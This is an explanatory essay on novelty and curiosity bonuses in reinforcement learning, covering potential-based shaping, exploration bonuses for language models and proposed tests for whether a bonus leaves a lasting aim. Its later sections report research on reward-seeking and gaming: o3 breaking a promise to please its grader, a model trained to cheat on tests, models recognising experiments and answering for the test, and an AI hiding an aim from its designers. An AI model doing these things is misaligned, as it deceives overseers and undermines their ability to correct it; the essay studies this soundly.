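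*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally. But they were much less sensitive to their scale, which is useful when nobody knows the right weight in advance.

### Making a novelty bonus cancel

Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this potential-based form. A count-based bonus rewards the robot for entering a new room and never subtracts that reward when it leaves. The size of the bonus also depends on the robot's history, whereas the potential Φ depends only on its current state.

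*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) converts such bonuses into a form that cancels out over an episode. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the basic method gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step. If an agent receives bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and doesn't discount, the method subtracts 1.0 at the end. With discounting, the deduction for each bonus has to grow with the delay. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 1 given ten steps before the end requires a deduction of about 2.9. In two small grid environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

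Forbes also presents a more general version whose correction can depend on the full history of bonuses. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its guarantee covers only tasks with separate episodes.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode when the bonus is for information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

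### Bonuses as estimates of the value of information

Lidayan and colleagues propose modelling the agent's problem as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP, in which a state consists of the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. Two robots in the same room are in different states if only one knows where the charger is. An agent that maximises expected task reward in a BAMDP explores exactly as much as it should, because it accounts for how each action will change what it knows.

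The value of a state then has two parts. The *value of opportunity* is how much the agent could expect to earn from its physical situation if it knew only what it knew at the start. The rest is the *value of information*, which comes from everything the agent has learned since. Searching an empty part of a maze increases the value of information because the agent can then confine its search to what remains, while watching static adds nothing.

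On this account, a novelty bonus is a rough estimate of an increase in the value of information. Designers need one because standard learning algorithms don't calculate that value. Counts, prediction errors and information gain are different estimates, and each fails where it doesn't match the true value. The noisy-TV problem is one such mismatch. Rewards for *avoiding* surprise help where unpredictable places are dangerous, but they fail in the opposite way in a safe environment, where the agent may just stare at a wall.

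Lidayan and colleagues then apply the potential formula to this larger state, so the potential φ can depend on what the agent has learned. They prove that if designers are searching for a learning algorithm, as in meta-reinforcement learning, a bonus is guaranteed never to favour a worse algorithm if and only if it has the potential form. They also prove that if an ordinary agent is learning a single policy, a bonus of this form eventually stops favouring worse policies as long as φ never falls and has an upper limit. This is because φ eventually gets so close to the highest value it will reach that no policy can gain a significant advantage by raising it.

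One of their tests has 100 levers, of which one gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers already tried, pulling a new lever gives a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and pulling an old one gives 0.9k − k, so a new lever gives 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents without one, and still learned to pull the correct lever every time.

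Other agents received a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. They kept switching between the correct lever and the others. An agent that pulls one of the other levers one time in ten loses an average of 1 per step in task reward but gains more than 3 in bonus. These agents had a lasting preference for variety, which Lidayan and colleagues count as a failure because it reduced the task reward.

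The method works just as well for a bonus that favours repetition. In another test, an agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid 90% of the time and the other 10%. Designers who know these odds can reward the agent for repeating whichever machine pays first. When this bonus was given directly, the trained agents stuck with the worse machine whenever it paid first. Using the bonus as a potential instead sped up learning and still let the agents reach the best strategy.

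In *Mountain Car*, the car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. A direct bonus for being far from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential avoided this problem but didn't help, perhaps because the agent lost the bonus whenever the car rolled back. The agent learned faster when the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had ever reached. This record never falls, so the agent doesn't lose the bonus when the car rolls back to gain speed.

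Lidayan and colleagues also describe how to convert a prediction-error bonus. One part would use a fixed model's error in each state as an ordinary potential. The other would reward the best accuracy the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent has no reason to keep watching.

Requiring that φ never falls amounts to assuming that knowledge never goes out of date. If φ records the agent's best past accuracy, the agent has no reason to recheck old facts in a changing world.

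### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Designers can also keep the bonus and train one policy to explore and another to do the task. *Never Give Up*, an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2020, trains a family of policies that share one network and learn from one another's experience. Each policy weights the bonus by its own β, which is zero for one of them. In the route example, a policy with a constant bonus of 0.25 would take the varied route forever, but the policy with no bonus would learn from those trips that the dull route gives more reward. After training, designers can use only the policy with no bonus.

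Later the same year, DeepMind's *Agent57* added a controller that learns which policy in the family to run at each stage of training. It was the first agent to exceed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses two policies to set the weight automatically. One learns from task reward alone. The other, the mixed policy, maximises

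(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and should never earn less task reward than the first. The method, called EIPO, alternates between letting each policy collect experience for the other to learn from. It raises α when the mixed policy falls behind on the task and lowers it when the bonus seems to help.

In the route example, the mixed policy initially takes the varied route, which gives it 1.15 against 1 for the dull route. The task-only policy earns 0.1 more per trip, so α rises. At α = 1.5 both routes give the mixed policy 2.5, and above that the dull route gives more, even counting the varied route's bonus. The robot then switches to the dull route, and the designer doesn't need to know the size of the gap in task reward. EIPO produced consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

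### Bonuses across many games

Most early successes of novelty bonuses came from a few games in which points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taiga and colleagues also tested bonuses on games where exploration is easy, comparing them with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best but occasionally a random one.

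The pseudo-count bonus had helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it did worse than ε-greedy exploration in every easier game except *Seaquest*. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched ε-greedy in the easier games. *NoisyNets*, which adds adjustable randomness to the agent's network and uses no bonus, was the most consistent method. It matched or beat ε-greedy in all of these games, though it did poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taiga and colleagues concluded that bonuses generally do harm when exploration is easy.

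*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found a similar pattern on all 57 games. Its method is ε-greedy exploration in which the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. This improved performance on the games that are hard to explore, with little or no loss on the others. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation often did even better on the hard games but significantly worse on the rest.

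These results fit the route example. Where random actions would have found the reward anyway, the bonus leads to no useful discoveries and still draws the agent away from the task. But the results don't show that this harm is unavoidable, because Agent57 and EIPO later used novelty bonuses and did well across the whole range of games. Both methods limit how much the bonus can affect the policy that does the task.

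### What counts as new for a text generator

Since 2025, researchers have also applied novelty bonuses to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. Usually, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. A common algorithm, *GRPO*, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*, which is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

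Such training tends to narrow the range of solutions, because the model repeats whatever has worked and may stop trying other approaches before it finds the best one. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

It is difficult to decide which texts are new. A language model's state is the problem plus everything it has written so far, so each new *token* (a word or part of a word) produces a new state. Almost every long answer is therefore unique, and exact counts fail as they do in video games. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, group existing bonuses by how much text is evaluated at once. Some bonuses count a token as new if the model gave it a low probability. Others are based on a whole chain of reasoning, for example on an estimate of how often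 the model has produced something similar.

Judging the novelty of single tokens takes little compute, but it treats surprising words as new ideas. A model can raise its score by writing incoherent text, since almost any random string of words is improbable. This resembles the television with a remote control, except that the model produces the randomness itself. Judging the whole answer makes the score harder to raise this way, but Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether current measures reliably detect meaningful novelty.

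Some methods use the model's confidence instead. One penalises certainty on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones, so that the model explores only where necessary.

### A cap on surprise

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They converted each chain of reasoning into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then into a short code that they could count. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts hardly distinguished different approaches.

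They turned to surprise instead. Their bonus B is the average surprise, −log p, of the tokens in an answer. The total reward is

task reward + ω × (the smaller of |task reward|/κ and αB)

where α scales the bonus, κ limits its size relative to the task reward, and ω is a weight that falls during training. For illustration, let ω = 1, α = 0.5 and κ = 4, and suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

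| Answer | Average surprise | Total if correct | Total if wrong | Total if wrong, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.2 | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Unusual | 0.4 | 1.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Incoherent | 5.0 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.50 |

The cap ensures that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Without it, nonsense would earn more than a routine correct answer. Among correct answers, unusual ones earn the most, and among wrong answers, confident ones lose the most. The cap does not completely remove the incentive for incoherence, because on a problem the model can't solve, nonsense still loses less than a coherent attempt. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, their cap would also be 0 and this incentive would disappear.

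Dai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, including two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. Average accuracy was 9.2% before training, 48.2% after ordinary GRPO and 50.6% after GRPO with the bonus. The task reward accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the bonus adds 2.4 percentage points.

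They also compared ways of reducing the weight ω.

| Weight during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls steadily | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Stays high, then drops suddenly | 50.6% |

A bonus that never faded gave no average gain, and the variety of the model's output kept fluctuating. The best schedule encouraged a lot of exploration early and then removed the bonus abruptly. However, the differences are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds more than three points to the score on that set.

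The surprise bonus had the useful side effect of keeping the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. During ordinary training, this difference gradually disappeared.

Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus in which several estimators predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and the model gets a larger bonus where they disagree more. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this disagreement behaves like a count-based bonus. With 16 estimators, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for the standard version of the same algorithm. The disagreement fell steadily over training, which partly withdrew the bonus automatically.

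In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) train a system without correct answers to check against. They also reward improbable reasoning steps, but add another safeguard by subtracting a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens can't dominate the total.

### Counting reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, found a way to use coin tosses to estimate how often a model has reached similar states. Each time the model reaches a state, the program tosses 20 coins and records each result as 1 or −1. A separate network learns to predict these results from the text. Because the results are random, the best it can do for a repeated state is to predict each coin's average. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the mean of the 20 squared averages is about 1/n. Smaller predictions therefore indicate more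 visits, and the program doesn't need to store the states.

The estimate 1/n measures the model's uncertainty about a state's reward, expressed as a variance. The uncertainty of the total reward is the square root of the sum of these variances over the whole answer. Many earlier methods instead took the square root at each step and added the results. For an answer of 100 steps with a variance of 1 at each, the correct uncertainty is 10, but these methods give 100, which makes long answers look far more promising than they are.

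The count still rewards some irrelevant novelty, such as program code in a problem that doesn't need it. Three filters reduce this by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens in each answer, dropping isolated ones that aren't part of a longer unusual passage, and removing content unrelated to the problem, including pointless repetition and rare characters that serve only to increase the bonus. Designers have to adapt the last filter to each task, so they still decide which differences matter.

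The method then compares answers to the same problem and gives a bonus only to those with above-average novelty. The bonus is capped at a set fraction of the advantage's absolute value. If that fraction is 0.2, an advantage of 1 can rise to at most 1.2, and an advantage of −1 can rise to at most −0.8. An advantage of zero can't change, so the bonus has no effect when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong.

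On six sets of mathematics problems, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with a refined algorithm called DAPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write database queries. With GRPO, the bonus raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0% on a test set similar to the training data, and from 74.7% to 78.0% on one that differed from it.

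On the second set of queries, the untrained model produced at least one correct query in 16 attempts for 94.6% of the questions. This fell to 82.9% after GRPO, and the novelty bonus raised it only to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Training made the model's first answer more accurate, but also eliminated correct answers that it could previously have found with more attempts.

### Rewarding only new answers that are correct

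Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure novelty by the distance between embeddings. For each problem, the program remembers the model's recent correct answers and compares new answers with these and with the others in the same group. The bonus is

1 − (similarity to the most similar of these answers)

if the answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong. Suppose all six answers to a problem are correct. Five use the same algebra in slightly different words, with a similarity of 0.95, and one uses geometry, with a similarity of 0.6 to the nearest other answer. GRPO alone gives every answer an advantage of zero. Hu and colleagues add their bonus after calculating the advantages, so the algebraic answers get 0.05 and the geometric one gets 0.4. Incoherent text earns nothing unless it somehow ends in the correct answer.

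They combined this bonus with a method for problems where every answer the model gives is wrong. The method takes the most promising unfinished solution, judged by how certain the model was while writing it, and has the model continue from there. A model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the following results on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
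|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both methods | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The gains were smaller on another model, where one-attempt accuracy rose from 57.9% to 58.9%. The full method also added more than five minutes to each training step, much of it spent calculating embeddings.

Hu and colleagues tried other measures of novelty in the same system. Rewarding surprising text gave 49.4% with one attempt and 67.9% with 16 attempts. Rewarding unusual sequences of four tokens gave 51.0% and 68.2%. Embeddings therefore outperformed these measures mostly when the model had several attempts at each problem, which supports the view that different wording is a poor measure of a different approach. This comparison is useful because, according to Yang and colleagues, nobody had tested the main novelty bonuses for language models on a shared benchmark.

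Limiting the bonus to correct answers does not make its size unimportant.

| Weight of the novelty bonus | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no novelty bonus at all. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a familiar approach always works and has a novelty of 0.05, while an unusual one works 60% of the time and has a novelty of 0.4. A success earns 1 plus the weight times the novelty, and a failure earns nothing. With a weight of 1, the average reward is 1.05 for the familiar approach and 0.84 for the unusual one. With a weight of 5, the averages are 1.25 and 1.80, so training should push the model toward the approach that fails more often.

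Hu and colleagues did not need to fade the bonus to get these gains. Two correct solutions earn the same task reward, so the model can vary between them without losing any. The program also stores only the six most recent correct answers to each problem, so unlike with lifetime counts, an approach can become new again after the model has stopped using it for a while. The bonus has this property even though its purpose is to find correct answers, not to give readers varied ones.

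## How a bonus could become the agent's own aim, and how to test for it

An agent trained with a novelty bonus keeps what it learned from the bonus after the designer removes it. A robot, for example, may go on entering unfamiliar rooms long afterward. It may have come to want novelty for its own sake, but there are more mundane explanations, and telling them apart takes experiments designed for that purpose.

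### Being rewarded for something and wanting it

When an action brings more reward than usual during training, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to take that action more often in similar situations. This works even if the agent doesn't want reward or have any notion of it. *Physics of RL*, an essay on which ways of thinking training favours, gives the extreme case of an agent that memorises a table of good actions for every environment it trains in.

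An agent's behavior after the bonus ends depends on how it makes its choices. The delivery robot earned a reward of 1 per trip on the dull route, and 0.9 plus a constant bonus of 0.25 on the varied route. Suppose the designer deletes the bonus.

If the robot plans each trip by calculating the total reward from the formula, it returns to the dull route immediately, because its preference for variety existed only in the formula. If it instead keeps a running estimate of each route's value, its estimate for the varied route is still 1.15. Suppose every trip moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. The estimate falls to 1.01 after eight trips and just below 1 after nine, so the robot switches after the ninth trip. But if the robot has stopped learning, it never updates the estimate and keeps taking the varied route.

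A robot that never switches is only acting on an out-of-date number, even though variety appears to be its aim. How long a behaviour lasts is therefore poor evidence of the agent's aim.

### Four things that may remain

Suppose the robot keeps entering unfamiliar rooms after the bonus has stopped. Any of these could explain it:

- Exploration as a means. The robot has learned that new rooms often contain chargers or shortcuts. This is the useful behaviour that Soares separated from curiosity as a drive and as a kind of fun.
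- Habit. Training made the robot likely to go through any door on its right, and it still does, whatever is behind the door.
- Novelty as an aim. The robot goes in to meet something new. It would give up some task reward to do so, even if the room couldn't help it with anything else.
- Pursuit of the reward signal. The robot wants a high score and believes that new rooms still raise it.

To have novelty as an aim in this sense, an agent must give something up for novelty even when novelty leads to nothing else, and must look for another way to get it when the usual way is blocked. The agent doesn't need to have feelings. A designer who wants to give an agent a taste for variety succeeds only if the agent has such an aim. The explanations can also be true together. For example, a robot might look for chargers, habitually turn right, and slightly prefer new rooms.

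### The parallel with evolution

Human curiosity is a well-known case of a means that became an end, as in Yudkowsky's account of boredom. If evolution could produce such an aim by accident, training an agent with a novelty bonus might too.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, warns in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) against confusing two ways to draw this comparison. The first compares evolution to a whole training run, with reproduction as the reward. People ended up wanting food, sex and status, which used to go along with having descendants, but few want as many descendants as possible. Similarly, an agent trained on a novelty bonus might end up wanting something that merely accompanied novelty in training, such as opening doors.

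The other way compares evolution to the programmer who writes the reward function, and a person's lifetime to the training run. Curiosity is then one of the rewards built into the brain, and each person develops particular wants by learning from those rewards. This is closer to a novelty bonus, which designers write into the reward by hand.

Human love of variety is only weak evidence that a temporary bonus would leave a lasting aim, because the brain keeps rewarding novelty throughout a person's life, whereas a designer can withdraw an agent's bonus. Designers can also test the agent and retrain it, which evolution could not do with an individual person.

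### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg worked out why evolution, or a designer, might reward something other than the final goal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they separate the reward R that an agent learns from and the fitness F that measures how well its life went. The best reward is

R* = the R for which an agent that learns from R achieves the highest average F

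where the average covers all the environments the agent might live in. Nothing in this definition makes R* equal to F. In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the amount it ate. In one version, the boxes held food only in the second half of its life. The best reward they found also paid the animal for opening boxes, so it already knew how to open them when the food arrived.

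An agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power could do no better than to maximise F directly, but a limited agent can sometimes achieve a higher F by maximising a different reward. Suppose a robot can plan only three steps ahead, and food lies six steps down a corridor. If only eating earns a reward, every plan the robot can consider scores zero, so it has no reason to go down the corridor. A small reward for entering places it hasn't visited lately would lead it down the corridor until the food was within three steps.

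Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) used a reward of this kind for a foraging agent in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. The agent earned a reward proportional to 1 − 1/c for returning to a place it had last visited c steps ago. The value of 1 − 1/c is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. This reward recovers while the agent stays away, unlike a bonus based on lifetime visits.

The designer rewards new places because they lead to food. The robot in the corridor can't plan far enough ahead to connect new places with food, so it pursues them as ends in themselves. The same goal can therefore be instrumental for the designer and terminal for the agent.

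Whether the designer can later remove the reward depends on which limitation it makes up for. If the robot hasn't yet learned the building's layout, it will need the reward only until it has. If the robot will never be able to plan more than three steps ahead, and the food keeps moving, it will always need the reward.

### Switching curiosity off

Byrnes thinks curiosity mainly makes up for ignorance. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), an earlier post in his series, he argues that a powerful AI that learns from scratch would need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world or itself, but that designers could probably switch the drive off later. By then, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned from experience that looking for new information and surprises helps with such problems. It would explore almost as if it were curious, but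 only as a means of inventing the solar cell.

Curiosity alone might not be enough even at the beginning. Byrnes suggests that a curious AI with no other guidance might spend forever finding patterns in clouds and ignore people and technology. He expects it to need a further drive to pay attention to things such as human language. Designers might be able to remove that drive later too.

Byrnes thinks leaving the drive on too long would be dangerous, because a curious AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of people. In his example, an AI finds the digits of π so interesting that it wipes out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate more of them. Designers might have to find the right moment to turn the drive off by trial and error, and he has no good answer for how to do this safely with an AI that might be deceiving them.

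Byrnes's proposal concerns the reward, but an agent might keep an aim it learned from that reward after the reward stops. He points out that many sets of values fit the same history of rewards. An agent that earned a bonus in a thousand new rooms could have learned to value new rooms, useful information, open doors or the bonus itself. Its rewards so far would be the same in each case, but its behavior after the bonus stopped would depend on which of these it had learned to value.

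In the online essay on curiosity that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. These very likely wouldn't look much like human curiosity. The suggestion fits their general view that training produces untidy goals.

Their suggestion that an AI might replace its curiosity drive with a calculation applies only to an AI that doesn't endorse the drive. Byrnes gives a reason to expect agents to keep their desires. The most obvious result of wanting something is getting more of it, so an agent that wants novelty will tend to want to keep wanting it. But he adds that people often have desires they would rather not have. Whether an agent would remove its drive therefore depends on what else training had taught it to want. If it had acquired novelty as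 an aim and foresaw that its designers meant to train it away, it would also have a reason to hide that aim.

### What experiments show about learned aims

In 2022, several researchers described agents that learned a different goal from the one their designers rewarded, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could run past it and still complete the level.

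A novelty bonus could fail in the same way. If new rooms were always to the right during training, the agent might learn to go right without becoming interested in novelty. To someone watching it in the same building, it would still seem to be seeking out new rooms.

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to study natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. For a trait that depends only on the question and answer,

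change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour answers that show the trait. Suppose half of an agent's answers show it, and a training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that show the trait then rises from 50% to 60%, whether or not the trait caused any of the reward.

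Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for being correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test questions, because agreeing with the suggestion had coincided with being correct often enough for training to reinforce it.

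By the same reasoning, a taste for novelty could spread without any novelty bonus if exploring often led to success. A novelty bonus could also strengthen something other than novelty. If a language model's unusual answers tended to be long, for example, training might leave it with a preference for long answers. But the equation describes how often a trait appears, so it does not establish that the agent pursues that trait as an aim.

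The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to predict how language models' behaviour changes during reinforcement learning. Its inputs are how common a behaviour is and how many standard deviations more reward it earns than the alternatives. The behaviour's *log-odds* (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence) then rise in proportion to that advantage. Using measurements from before reinforcement learning began and a constant fitted to a single run, the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

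Suppose 1% of an agent's choices favour novelty, and a bonus raises the log-odds of these choices by 0.01 per training step. Their share reaches 50% after about 460 steps and 99% after about 920. The designer then removes the bonus and continues training the agent on the task.

If choosing novelty now makes no difference to task reward, its share stays at 99%. If it reduces task reward enough to lower the log-odds by 0.01 per step, the share takes about 460 more steps to fall to 50%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real advantages change during training. But removing a reward for a behaviour is different from training the agent to stop, which requires the behaviour to earn less than the alternatives.

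### When agents pursue the reward itself

An agent might also learn to pursue the reward signal, and would then seek novelty only while it believed that novelty would be rewarded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis about what training produces, because pursuing reward is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about how to achieve something else.

Højmark and colleagues call a language model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the program or model that scores its answers, will reward. A reward-seeker is difficult to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because it then behaves like an obedient model. They therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the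 other's implied the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
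|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

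Other models may not develop this tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The o3 result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

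The variety of training tasks may explain some of the differences between models. A simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An agent gets better at a trick specific to one game only by playing that game, but it may get better at thinking about what the grader wants by playing any of them. The model assumes that such thinking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specialised skills do. The paper proposes experiments to check these assumptions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a quantitative framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

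If a designer added a novelty bonus to every environment, seeking novelty would also work in all of them. Varied training might then favour a general search for new things over habits such as turning right. It might equally favour pursuing the reward signal, and either kind of agent could earn the full bonus.

The experiments with o3, Olmo and arithmetic hints involved other rewards, so they don't show what remains after a novelty bonus is removed. Dai and colleagues abruptly withdrew a novelty bonus during training, but they compared the resulting models by their accuracy on mathematics problems, which doesn't show whether a model would still give anything up to produce an unusual answer.

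### An untried option in the last round

To find out how a bonus still affects an agent after training, a designer could train two agents in the same way, one with the bonus and one without, then stop all learning and compare their choices. The agent trained without the bonus shows which behaviour the task alone produces. Both agents must be able to base their choices on the payoffs and the number of rounds left. The designer can check this by giving them familiar options and seeing whether they choose correctly.

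In the last round of an experiment, new information can't improve any later choice if the agent carries nothing over to another task. Suppose the agent has three buttons in that round. It knows that A gives a reward of 0.6 and D gives 0.25. It has never pressed C, but knows that C gives a fixed reward between 0 and 0.5, with every amount equally likely.

An agent that explores only as a means presses A. An agent with novelty as an aim presses C if it values a first try at more than the 0.35 it expects to lose. An agent that pursues the reward signal presses C only if it believes a large enough bonus still applies. An agent with a habit presses whatever its training made likely. To make habit unlikely to lead to C, the designer should put C where the agent has rarely found anything new.

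Limiting C to 0.5 also rules out Thompson sampling as an explanation for pressing C. An agent that uses Thompson sampling might try option B in the earlier two-option example even in the last round, because it could randomly guess that B pays 1. It would never press C, because no plausible guess about C exceeds 0.6. Button D helps detect careless mistakes. Over many runs, an agent that sometimes presses the wrong button should press C and D about equally often, while one with a taste for novelty should press C more often than D.

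### A rising price for novelty

A designer can also deduct reward for trying something new and increase the deduction until the agent refuses. In the two-option example, with n rounds left, trying B was worth 0.16 × (n − 1) − 0.2 to an agent that cared only about the task. Suppose a second agent also values the first try of anything new at 0.3. The largest deduction each agent would accept to try B is as follows.

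| Rounds left | Exploration as a means | Novelty as an aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; it would need a payment of 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.54 |

Both agents give up more reward to try B when more rounds remain, because both can use the information. The difference between them is 0.3 in every row and measures how much the second agent values novelty itself. Testing at several lengths helps distinguish this preference from a mere overestimate of how useful B will be in later rounds, which should make an agent give up too much when many rounds remain but have no effect when none do.

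An agent acting out of simple habit ignores the fee and keeps pressing the new button even when the fee is higher than any reasonable interest in novelty would justify. A reward-seeker that expects a bonus of 0.3 accepts the same fees as the agent with novelty as an aim, and one that knows the bonus has ended accepts the same fees as the agent that explores as a means. The fees an agent accepts therefore can't show on their own whether it values novelty itself or believes that novelty still earns a bonus.

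Training could also produce a more complicated habit. An agent that often faced fees while earning the bonus might have learned to accept low ones and refuse high ones. To rule this out, the designer has to offer novelty in a setting where none of the agent's practised behaviours would lead to it.

### Novelty where habit would not lead

Suppose during training the robot always found new rooms behind doors on its right. It also learned to pull a lever on its left to open a cupboard containing a charger. In the test, the doors on the right lead to rooms it has visited hundreds of times. The lever now opens a room it has never entered but can see through a window. The robot has finished its deliveries, its battery is full, and it knows nothing in the new room will be useful later.

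A robot that explores out of habit goes through the doors on the right. One that explores only as a means to other goals stays where it is, because the new room can't help with any of them. One that has novelty as its own aim pulls the lever to reach the new room, using a familiar action for a new purpose. A robot that seeks reward also pulls the lever if it believes that new rooms still count towards its score.

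A designer could separate the last two by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method for a language model. One copy of the model would read documents implying that its grader rewards new kinds of answer, and the other would read that the grader rewards familiar ones. If the model pursued novelty for its own sake, both copies should keep some preference for new answers. If it pursued reward, the second copy should prefer familiar answers. The designer could give a robot a button that raises the bonus counter but reveals nothing new. A robot that understood the button and wanted a high score would keep pressing it, while one that wanted novelty would soon lose interest.

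| What remains | Untried button, last round | Rising fee | New room behind the lever | Belief that familiar things now earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration as a means | Presses A | Pays only for useful information | Stays where it is | Still explores when it helps the task |
| Habit | Presses the usual position | Ignores the fee | Uses the doors on the right | No change |
| Novelty as an aim | Presses C if novelty is worth the loss | Pays a fixed amount extra, even in the last round | Pulls the lever | Keeps seeking novelty |
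| Pursuit of the reward signal | Presses C only if it expects a bonus | Pays up to the bonus it expects | Pulls the lever only if it expects a bonus | Chooses familiar things |

These predictions assume that the agent doesn't recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes worked out that an experiment was comparing users' preferences with the grader's, and followed the users' preferences because they thought the test would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the question.

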